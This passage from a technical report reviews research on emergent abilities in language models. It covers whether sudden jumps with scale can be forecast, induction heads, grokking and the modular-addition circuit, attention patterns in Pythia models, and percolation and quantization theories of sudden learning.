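Berti and colleagues describe another jump that appears in a continuous measure, the model's loss. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large set of web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the data, the model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. They explain that the biographies and the web text compete for the model's limited capacity, so the model learns the biographies only when doing so reduces its overall loss more than learning further web text would.

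Other evidence suggests gradual change. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed public scores for thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found continuous curves with no sharp transitions, though some curves went down as well as up. This is good evidence against a universal threshold in model size, but weaker evidence against thresholds within a single family of models. Families with different training data could each have a sharp threshold at a different size, and combining them would produce a smooth curve.

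### Could anyone have predicted it?

A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if it predicts when the ability we care about will arrive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that we often care about the ability to succeed on the strict measure, because that determines whether people find a model useful. Developers also learn about many new abilities by watching how people use a model, so researchers may find the right smooth measure only in hindsight.

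One failed forecast concerned the test of word meanings in context. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when the prompt contained one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a model that could read text in both directions. But Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later did better than chance without such a change, when it was scaled up from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

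In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the strict measure but made it far more sensitive. Their method asks a model the same question repeatedly until it gives one or two correct answers or reaches a limit of about 100,000 attempts, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts to get a success rate. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with model size.

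If every token's loss falls at the same rate and eventually approaches zero, the success rate should be

exp(−cN^(−α)),

where c and α are now both positive. This is the same curve as in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. Taking the logarithm of the success rate, changing its sign and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line against the logarithm of size. Researchers can therefore measure small models, extend the line and read off the expected score of a larger one.

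Hu and colleagues predicted the performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters from smaller models with 30 million to 1.5 billion. Their best of four predictions was a success rate of 5.987% on a set of programming problems, where the actual rate was 5.990%. The other three differed from the actual rates by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. To get such precise results, they had to fit a separate curve to each question, because easy questions approach 100% while hard ones are still near zero. With one curve for the whole test, all four errors were between about 9% and 21%. Even those predictions are impressive, because an ordinary test might have missed these abilities in the smaller models.

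However, Hu and colleagues found that success improved faster than the formula predicted on five of eight tasks in which the model has to work out an unusual rule from four examples. On these five, the improvement sped up as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, so parts of the curves were missing. Performance improved very smoothly on one task, which involves dates, and somewhat irregularly on the others. Fitting the formula to the smaller models would have led to underestimates of the larger models' performance on the five accelerating tasks.

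Hu and colleagues proved that if success on each step of a task follows the formula, having several steps slows progress compared with the formula. Many researchers had suggested that it causes this kind of acceleration. The easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the hardest one limits success on the whole task. Having several steps can explain why a score starts near zero, but not why it later rises faster than expected.

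Hu and colleagues propose that a model may contain more than one internal method for a task. One works better in small models but improves slowly, while another starts badly but improves quickly. Progress speeds up when the second overtakes the first. A formula with two methods fits the measurements better, but it has more adjustable numbers. Each task had only 20 questions, and the researchers call their own test of this explanation superficial.

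Their sampling method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because random guesses score 25%. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why scores on these questions are hard to predict. They followed the calculation of a score step by step, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the probability a model gave to the correct answer tracked training compute closely for about 90% of the questions. After they divided this probability by the total probability of all the options, it tracked compute that closely for only about 40% of the questions.

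The wrong options make accuracy on multiple-choice questions hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1% and the best wrong option 2%. A larger model gives them 3% and 5%, and an even larger one 9% and 8%. The correct option's probability triples each time, but only the largest model chooses it. To forecast that change, a researcher would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too. The Brier score, a continuous measure, doesn't help because it also depends on them. Schaeffer had proposed continuous measures to make progress more predictable, but found that some of them are not predictable either.

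Du and colleagues' threshold has a similar limitation. Researchers can use a measured curve of scores against loss to predict the scores of other models trained on the same data. But Du and colleagues found the threshold, a loss of 2.2, by observing models that crossed it, and couldn't calculate it beforehand. The value also depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so it doesn't apply to other developers' models.

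Models that predict text almost equally well can still differ in ability if their training data differ. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training the same model in Basque, once with some English text and once without. The two versions predicted Basque text almost equally well, but only the one trained with English improved suddenly on multiple-choice questions, by eight points. The other had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

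Forecasting therefore works for some abilities and fails for others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and adds that choosing the measure carefully reduces the irregularities but doesn't eliminate them.

### Is the ability new?

Lu and colleagues (2023) questioned whether larger models had gained separate abilities. According to Berti and colleagues, the study tested models from four families on 22 tasks, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The two exceptions tested factual knowledge of Hinduism and the grammar of sentences with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed emergent abilities were a single ability, in-context learning, which means working out a task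 from examples in the prompt. They attributed the rest to memory and knowledge of language. In a monograph on neural networks, Zhao accepts this division for some abilities.

The argument reduces the number of new abilities, but it does not explain how in-context learning itself appears. That is the main thing left to explain if in-context learning causes the other jumps. Hu and colleagues' eight tasks test this ability specifically, and on five of them it improved faster than expected.

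Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' conclusion still applies, because later models are much stronger. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 87.7% on difficult science questions, above human experts. Lu and colleagues' results certainly don't limit what later models can do, but a high score doesn't show which ability produced it. Testing newer models before and after they learn to follow instructions, with and without examples, would show more directly whether the conclusion still applies.

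Small models may also already have an ability but not show it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a task, could bring out abilities that small models didn't show when prompted. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a similar case. Training a model to follow instructions had seemed to help only at around 100 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got the same benefit with smaller models of a different design. In such cases, scale made the ability easier to bring out rather than creating it. If the fine-tuning is long enough, however, the model may be learning the task for the first time.

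Whether a model shows an ability can depend on the prompt as well as the model's scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out its reasoning before the answer, helped LaMDA solve more mathematical word problems, but only in versions trained with about 10^23 operations or more. Above that threshold, a new prompt could produce the ability immediately, without any change to the model's parameters.

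When a model's success rate is very low, it can be unclear whether the model has the ability being tested. Picking five digits at random gives the right five-digit sum once in 100,000 attempts on average, so a model with that success rate may have learned nothing about addition. On a programming problem, however, random characters would almost never produce a working program, so the same rate means that the model has learned something relevant. Hu and colleagues faced this problem in a task that asks for the film described by a row of emoji. They removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce those titles by chance.

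Researchers have to look inside the network to learn whether a model has a new way of solving a task or has improved an old one, because even a reliable count of successes can't show this. Berti and colleagues adopt the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, who count an ability as emergent only if a simpler description of the network's internal workings can explain it. By this standard, a sudden rise in the score is neither necessary nor sufficient. Researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed haven't been tested this way.

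*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reaches a similar position. It attributes some reported jumps to the choice of measure, but notes that others also appear in continuous measures and in a network's internal activity during a single training run. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour come from a real change of mechanism.

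## Abrupt learning during the training of a single network

Comparisons between finished models always have gaps, because nobody trains a model at every size between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Any two models also start from unrelated random parameters. Studying a single network during training avoids both problems. Each training step changes the network's parameters slightly, and developers can save a copy, called a checkpoint, as often as they like. Researchers can also move a component from a later checkpoint into an earlier one to test what it does.

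The control variable is now the amount of training, counted in steps or tokens. Each step changes the network only slightly, so a continuous measure of the network cannot strictly jump. Calling a change "sudden" can therefore only mean that most of it happens in a small part of the training.

Sudden learning during training can produce a jump in ability between model sizes. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model would learn to copy a long number after 200,000, 150,000 and 100,000 training steps respectively, and a developer stops training all three at 143,000. Only the large model can copy the number, although the medium one was 7,000 steps away from learning to. But if models of every size learn an ability at the same point in training, the finished models will show no such jump.

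### How induction heads copy from earlier text

Lu and colleagues attributed many of the jumps between models to in-context learning, but this did not explain how that ability appears. Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced much of in-context learning to a simple mechanism. Almost all language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights form its attention pattern. Most transformers also have layers called MLPs, which process each token separately.

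A reader who sees "Captain Ferris counted the boats. The crew waited for Captain" expects "Ferris" next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads together make the same prediction. The first head records at "Ferris" that the previous token was "Captain". The other, called the induction head, acts at the second "Captain". It searches for a token that followed "Captain" earlier, finds "Ferris" and raises its probability.

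The mechanism needs two layers because a head computes each attention weight from only the current token and the token it might attend to. It can't use information about the token preceding the one it might attend to unless a head in the earlier layer has copied that information there. The same two heads work for any pair of tokens, so researchers can identify induction heads by testing whether they continue repeated sequences of random tokens.

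### The narrow window in which they form

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. To measure learning from context, they compared the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token a probability 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, compared with less than 1.2 times before the rise.

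Induction heads formed in the same window, which covers only about 1% of training for a large model. Loss normally falls ever more slowly, but in this window it fell faster for a while, leaving a bump in the loss curve. The bump is remarkable because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so learning something like arithmetic would barely affect it. Models with only one layer had no bump, formed no induction heads and learned little from context.

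The changes in individual predictions also fit the mechanism. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that had appeared before. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The timing alone does not show that induction heads caused the improvement. Apart from some experiments with a different dataset, all the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order, and the largest had only 15 checkpoints. Learning to combine computations from several layers might also have produced other, unknown mechanisms at the same time as the induction heads.

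The final difference was about 0.4 in models of all sizes with at least two layers, so the formation of induction heads alone does not explain why only the largest models can do certain tasks. Larger models may use the same kind of head on more abstract material. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head attended to the matching words in a translation. Another worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. Of the four types of line, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

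### Changing when induction heads can form

Olsson and colleagues then made induction heads easier to form. Each token has a list of numbers called a key, which heads use to find the tokens they are searching for. The researchers mixed the key of each token, k_j, with that of the token before it:

new k_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1).

The network learns the proportion s, which lies between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, a single head can detect which token came before the one it attends to. One-layer models with smeared keys learned from context, and models with more layers did so earlier than they had without them. This also counts against the idea that the real cause was learning to combine layers, since a one-layer model has none to combine.

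The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all the learning from context came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the score for learning from context, because the damage made tokens harder to predict in other ways and left more room for copying to help. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced learning from context, but the researchers were less sure these heads were its main source. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence is mostly that the changes happened together.

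Induction heads may not remain the main mechanism for learning from solved examples in a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites evidence that some of them later turn into a different kind of head, which takes over most of this learning. The loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used would not reveal such a change.

The training text also affects when induction heads form and whether in-context learning develops at all. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay the formation of these heads. The survey also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2022), in which small transformers learned from context only when the training data had many rare items and the same items tended to recur close together. In some of these experiments, the ability later faded although the training loss was still falling.

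### Grokking: a long delay and then a jump

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found a stranger delay in networks learning modular arithmetic, which works like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 is 2. They used a "clock" with 97 numbers and showed the network each number as a symbol unrelated to the others. In their main example, the network trained on half of the division problems on this clock and had to work out the other half.

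The network answered almost all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. On problems it had not trained on, it made very little visible progress until 100,000 steps, and its accuracy approached 100% only after nearly a million steps. The researchers called this late improvement "grokking".

The rise looks sudden partly because the graph gives equal space to each tenfold increase in steps. The stretch from 100,000 to a million steps takes up only the last sixth of the graph, but would take up nine tenths on an ordinary scale. Power and colleagues had also left out weight decay in this example to show how late the improvement could begin. Weight decay shrinks all the parameters a little at every step, and in their other experiments it helped networks generalise from much less data.

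The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. When a network was trained on about 25–30% of all the problems in a task about rearranging five objects, it needed 40–50% more steps for each 1% of the data removed. Five such reductions would make training five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training problems and on the remaining problems rose more or less together.

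### The circuit behind the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised the answers for those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest did not approach 100% until about 10,000 passes through the training data.

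The network had learned to add by rotation. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, the position of 2. In the same way, the network represents the numbers a and b as angles and gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

This is largest when c is the right answer. The whole number k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle, and the network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With just one of them, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. Adding all five in equal proportions gives the right answer a much clearer lead, with a score of 5 against about 2.6 for the best wrong answer.

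When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

They then measured two losses at earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies to test how well the rotation circuit worked without the memorised answers. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies to test how much the network relied on the circuit. Both losses changed steadily well before the jump. The network first memorised the training sums, then built the circuit, and then lost the memorised answers as weight decay shrank the parameters that stored them. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in this last stage, when the circuit was already in place.

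Suppose, for example, that the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 1, 3, 4 and 4 points at four successive checkpoints, while leftovers from memorisation favour a wrong answer by 5, 5, 5 and 1. The network is wrong at the first three checkpoints and right at the fourth. Most of the useful learning happened before the third checkpoint, and the answer changed at the fourth because the interference shrank.

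During grokking, the mechanism inside the network develops gradually, although performance on new problems improves suddenly. Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure, the usual answer to the scoring objection, would not have revealed this gradual progress. In Power and colleagues' division example, the loss on new problems got worse between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it improved. The researchers who studied modular addition could see steady progress only after they knew which part of the network to measure.

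Researchers can also change the delay. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that controlling the size of the starting parameters can produce or eliminate grokking. The same ability can therefore appear with or without a long plateau, so a plateau is not evidence that a task needs a breakthrough.

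The cause of the delay is less settled. One theory is that a memorising circuit competes with a general one, and weight decay favours the general one because it achieves the same result with smaller parameters. This theory correctly predicted that a network can lose the ability again if training continues on too little data. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, and Nanda and colleagues also found no grokking without regularisation. But Power and colleagues' most extreme example had no weight decay. Thilak and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an instability in training may sometimes have a similar effect.

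Nobody has shown that the measurements from grokking experiments apply to large language models, which train on far more data and repeat it much less.

### Attention patterns learned at random times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden learning in ordinary language models. They used the Pythia family, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random seed.

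The researchers gave each model a prompt with one correct next token and searched for the first checkpoint at which the model gave that token the highest probability. The tasks included finishing a repeated string of numbers, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

All 20 runs with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to copy the numbers, but some runs with smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned at quite different times. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose steeply between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump doesn't come from scoring only the most likely token.

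To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the earlier model but replaced one head's attention pattern with the one from the later model. After testing each head this way, they selected the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token and replaced their patterns together. This recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints. In the copying task, two of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the token to be copied, much like the two steps of an induction head.

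The earlier model could therefore do most of the task once it attended to the right tokens. But the test somewhat favors this conclusion, because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. Across different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, the selected heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random choices. So the mechanism is partly shared, but much of it varies from prompt to prompt.

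How abrupt the learning appears also depends on how it is measured. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens of text. The whole window that Olsson and colleagues reported was only 2.5 billion tokens wide, so a change of similar speed could fit almost entirely between two Pythia checkpoints. Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than a score on a single prompt.

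### Why some patterns take so long to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed tasks that have one. In one task, the network receives 16 random bits and has to predict 16 more. Each new bit depends on whether the sum of three particular earlier bits is odd or even, and the network has to learn which three. A network that has learned only two of them still can't predict better than chance, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This helps explain why progress is invisible for so long.

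The loss stayed flat and then fell in steps. At one step the researchers examined closely, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the bits needed for one prediction. Different runs learned the predictions in different orders and at different times.

The task was hardest when each prediction depended on about half of the bits. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8. With 32 bits, the networks made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each prediction depended on one bit or on all 32.

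When the researchers directed the heads towards the right bits, the plateau disappeared. On a task that needed 8 of the 16 bits, the network had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, but with this help it learned the task in under 1,000. In a second task, the network had to predict how a row of coloured cells would change, based on each cell's neighbours. Longer rows led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the network learned nothing in 10,000 steps. With help, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

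Adding more attention heads also sped up learning in both tasks, as long as each head was large enough. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for the right pattern, so a larger model has more chances to find it. This would explain why larger Pythia models learn earlier, but those models differ in other ways too. The study covers only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The correct patterns in its artificial tasks also have fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find a different position in every text.

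*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a study that found less variation between runs. Abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training, although a few runs differed substantially. Both results can be right, because two runs may pass through the same broad stages and still learn to answer a particular prompt many thousands of steps apart.

### What an average hides

If runs learn an ability at random times, some will still lack it when training ends. This is one possible cause of the split that Zhao and colleagues found in their addition networks, where runs of the same size either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. They also found a split in grammar, where the failed runs had learned a different rule.

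In this experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the main one, and every question in the training data fitted both rules. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

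Zhao and colleagues also had the networks copy other statements, and varied the share that had a clause in the middle. Such statements encourage the main-verb rule. When the share reached 10%, the average score across 80 runs jumped from near zero to about 80%. But few individual runs scored near that average. Some scored zero, and the others scored between 80% and 100%.

An average can also hide a change. With 90% of these sentences, networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, and some scored zero. If, say, a fifth of the six-layer networks had scored zero and the rest 100%, a graph of averages would show only a modest improvement from 70% to 80%, although almost every six-layer network had learned a consistent rule.

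In a counting task, average performance across runs fell as networks became wider, then rose again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving with width.

These splits were not visible in the training loss. In the experiment with exam questions, the training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, but their losses on the questions formed several. Two runs can therefore have almost the same training loss, the measure that developers follow most closely, and still differ in what they can do.

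### Several measures in one small transformer

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, reported a sudden change in a much simpler ability, spelling words. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

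Around passes 230 to 250 of 600, several measures began to change together while the loss kept falling smoothly. The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. In one example, the model first wrote mostly "y", then sometimes "yo", and finally "you".

Hong and Hong also divided the text into groups of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. They then divided the variance of these counts by their average, which gives 1 for events that occur independently at a constant rate (a Poisson distribution). The ratio fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. They interpreted this as a reorganisation of the model's language.

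A simpler explanation predicts the same reversal. If each of the 21 words is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Another of the paper's measures, the overall difference from a Poisson distribution, would change for the same reason. These measures therefore add little evidence beyond the fact that the model spelled more words correctly. The simpler explanation doesn't account for why the first ratio briefly moved back towards 1 during the change.

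The measures also depend on a cutoff. The model normally wrote the most probable character, so a small change in probability could change which character it wrote and turn an incorrect word into a correct one. The study used one small body of text and five runs, and it did not manipulate the model's internal workings. It also tested only one size of model, so it cannot show whether the change sharpens in larger systems, as a phase transition should.

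### Which mechanisms pass the manipulation test

The most demanding test described at the start of the report is to find a mechanism, remove it and put it back. The studies differ widely in how many of these steps they completed.

| Finding | Removing the mechanism | Supplying it or changing how it forms |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in small models | Learning from context falls sharply | Smeared keys let it appear in one-layer models, and earlier in others |
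| Induction heads in large models | Not tested | Weak evidence from smeared keys |
| Rotation circuit for modular addition | Accuracy falls to chance | No grokking without regularisation |
| Attention patterns in Pythia models | Not tested | Patching brings the ability forward by one checkpoint |
| Attention patterns in artificial tasks | Not tested | Directing attention removes the plateau |
| Word formation in a small transformer | Not tested | Not tested |

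The evidence that a mechanism produces an ability is strongest for induction heads in small models. Smearing the keys changed when these heads could form during training, and the timing of the ability changed too. This is stronger evidence than removing a head from a finished model, which shows only that the model now depends on it. Removal experiments show that the ability depends on the rotation circuit, which is also the most completely explained mechanism, but its task matters little in itself. For the Pythia models, patching shows that the right attention patterns are nearly enough to produce the ability, but not that a model needs those particular heads.

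Chen and colleagues (2024), cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, studied models that learn to fill in missing words. They found that attention heads that follow grammatical relations formed before the models improved on a grammar test. Suppressing this kind of attention delayed the improvement.

None of these studies predicted when a particular run would gain an ability. Nanda and colleagues, for example, could measure the circuit's early growth only because they had found its five frequencies in the finished network. According to the survey, almost all the evidence that internal changes come before new behaviour has this limitation. To forecast an ability, researchers would need to choose a measure in advance and apply it while the network is still failing the task.

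## Models that derive sudden abilities from gradual learning

To forecast an ability that a network doesn't have yet, researchers need a theory of when it should appear. Since 2023 they have proposed several mathematical models in which a network learns facts or skills gradually but gains an ability suddenly. The models are based on different assumptions about the training data, so their predictions differ about what would make an ability appear earlier or later.

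### A graph of objects and properties

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) applied percolation to language learning. They invented a language with a simple grammar, 900 objects and 18,000 properties, divided evenly into ten classes. A sentence is valid only if it gives an object a property from its own class. For instance, a man can be tall, but a telephone can't. The training text pairs each object with only 15% of the properties in its class. They trained a small transformer on a constant supply of new sentences. The model had to write its own sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences around given words.

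The ability is recognizing that an object and a property belong together without having seen them paired. Suppose a learner reads that a man walks, a man is stoic, a lawyer walks and a telephone rings. If each object and property is a node, and each pair in the text is a link, a path leads from "lawyer" to "walks" to "man" to "stoic". The learner could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. No path leads from "lawyer" to "rings". Once most of the objects and properties in a class are connected to one another by such paths, the learner can infer most of the class's valid pairs.

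Let E be the number of objects in a class, K the number of properties, and p the share of possible pairs that the learner has seen. An object links to about pK properties, and each of these links to about pE objects. As in a random graph, a giant component forms when each object leads on average to more than one other, so the threshold is where p²EK = 1, or

p = 1/√(EK).

For 90 objects and 1,800 properties, the threshold is about 402 links, or 0.25% of the 162,000 possible pairs. At that point, a typical object has four or five known properties, and about 80% of the properties have no known object. With four times as many properties, the class needs twice as many links, so training should take twice as long to reach the threshold.

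The transformer learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which objects can go with which verbs, and soon afterwards it got much better at unscrambling sentences that need only this knowledge. It learned to match objects to descriptive properties later and more gradually. Its accuracy eventually reached 30–35%. Memorising the pairs in the text could have given at most 20%, so it had worked out pairs it had never seen.

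When Lubana and colleagues changed the number of properties, the start of this later improvement moved in proportion to the square root of that number, as predicted. But the start of unscrambling for descriptive sentences moved in proportion to the number raised to the power 1.5, so with four times as many properties it took eight times as long to begin. With 1,800 objects, the power was close to 2. The researchers cannot yet explain this faster growth. Percolation therefore predicts how the start shifts for the ability it describes directly, but not for a task that builds on that ability.

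Even the successful prediction covers only how the timing changes, not the number of training steps, because nobody knows how often a network must see a pair before the pair counts as a link. The theory is exact only for a learner that can follow paths of any length. As in a random graph, the predicted curve has a corner instead of a jump. If a few objects have far more links than the rest, as in real text, the curve can begin to rise even more smoothly.

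The model predicts that if the text never contained more than a few hundred of a class's pairs, the network would never generalise, however long it trained. This prediction is unusual among theories of learning. Lubana and colleagues left tests on language models to future work. Such a test would need a list of objects, properties and classes in ordinary text, where the boundaries are much less clear.

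### Skills learned whole, in order of frequency

Percolation explains one ability at a time, but not why a language model's average error falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that this smooth fall consists of many small jumps. They assume that prediction depends on separate skills, or "quanta", that a network either has or lacks, and that networks learn the most useful skills first. They also assume that the k-th most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number.

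Suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill, and its average error is b before the network learns that skill and a afterwards. A network with the first n skills has an avoidable loss of b − a on every prediction that needs a later skill. The total avoidable loss is therefore

(b − a) × (share of predictions needing skills n + 1, n + 2, …).

The sum of k^−(α+1) over all skills after the nth is approximately n^−α/α, so the avoidable loss falls as n^−α. The table shows the case α = 1, where the second skill is a quarter as common as the first and the tenth is a hundredth as common.

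| Skills learned, n | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable loss left, as a share of the loss with no skills | 39% | 5.8% | 0.60% | 0.061% | 0.0061% |
| Part of that remainder removed by the next skill | 39% | 8.7% | 0.99% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

Learning the second skill visibly lowers the loss. Learning the 1,001st removes only a thousandth of the remaining loss, which would be too small to distinguish from noise on any ordinary graph, but someone who needs that skill sees the network go from failing to succeeding.

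Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a network with ten times the parameters holds ten times the skills. They also assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. If that number is 1,000 and one text in a million requires the skill, it should appear after about a billion texts. Halving the skill's frequency doubles the data needed. In principle, developers could therefore forecast an ability by counting how often the training text requires it, which no other model here allows.

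Limited capacity can make rare material much harder to learn than this rule implies. Berti and colleagues report that in the experiment with invented biographies described earlier, the training needed grew exponentially as the biographies became rarer. A model also had to exceed a certain size before it learned them at all.

The quantization model works well on data built to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 tasks, some of which appeared far more often than others. Each task was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss followed the predicted power law.

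The evidence from language models is weaker. For six Pythia models, the average loss fell with size as a power law with exponent 0.083, so a model ten times larger has a 17% lower loss. A seventh, larger model didn't fit the curve. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which the researchers suggest is because those tokens depend on several skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small jumps can reproduce any smooth curve. Each size was also trained only once, so a sharp drop could be due to chance.

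They tried to find the skills directly in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the model's parameters. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory, but the test could hardly have failed, because an uncertainty that wide would also fit values of α from 0.04 to 0.44. A tenfold larger model would have a 9% lower loss at the lowest of these values and a 64% lower loss at the highest.

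According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. Under the original assumptions, with α = 1, a network trained for ten times as many steps learns only about three times as many skills. In the paper's "Domino" model, a network learns skills at a steady rate, so it learns ten times as many, which seems to fit published results better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) corrects the quantization model for repeated text. Repetition adds no rare skills to the data, so the paper's formula limits the number of skills by both model size and the amount of distinct text. A bigger model therefore helps less when new text runs short.

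### Why a single skill takes off

The quantization model assumes that each skill is learned all at once. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived nearly sudden learning from the equations of training. In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters. Each parameter grows faster when the other is larger, so progress is slow while both are small, then speeds up until the skill is nearly complete.

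The result is an S-shaped logistic curve. A skill that starts at 1% of full strength might reach 7%, 36%, 80% and 97% after successive equal periods of training. A skill half as common follows the same curve at half the speed. Each skill is a crossover, in the terms used earlier. Adding up skills whose frequencies follow a power law gives the same relations between loss and scale that Michaud and colleagues had argued for less formally.

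The equations describe a learner that has the right skills built in and only has to strengthen them, but a real network must first learn which input bits matter. Nam and colleagues allowed for this with one adjustable number, which they set using a network trained on a single task. The model then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five tasks as training time, data or network size increased. This is impressive, but the tasks were odd-or-even problems that share no parts, and language skills probably overlap much more.

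*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) drops the assumption of power-law frequencies. It describes training as jumps between internal algorithms and derives the fall in loss from how those algorithms are arranged. Researchers would have to work out that arrangement from a network's parameters, which is much harder than counting skills in a text.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

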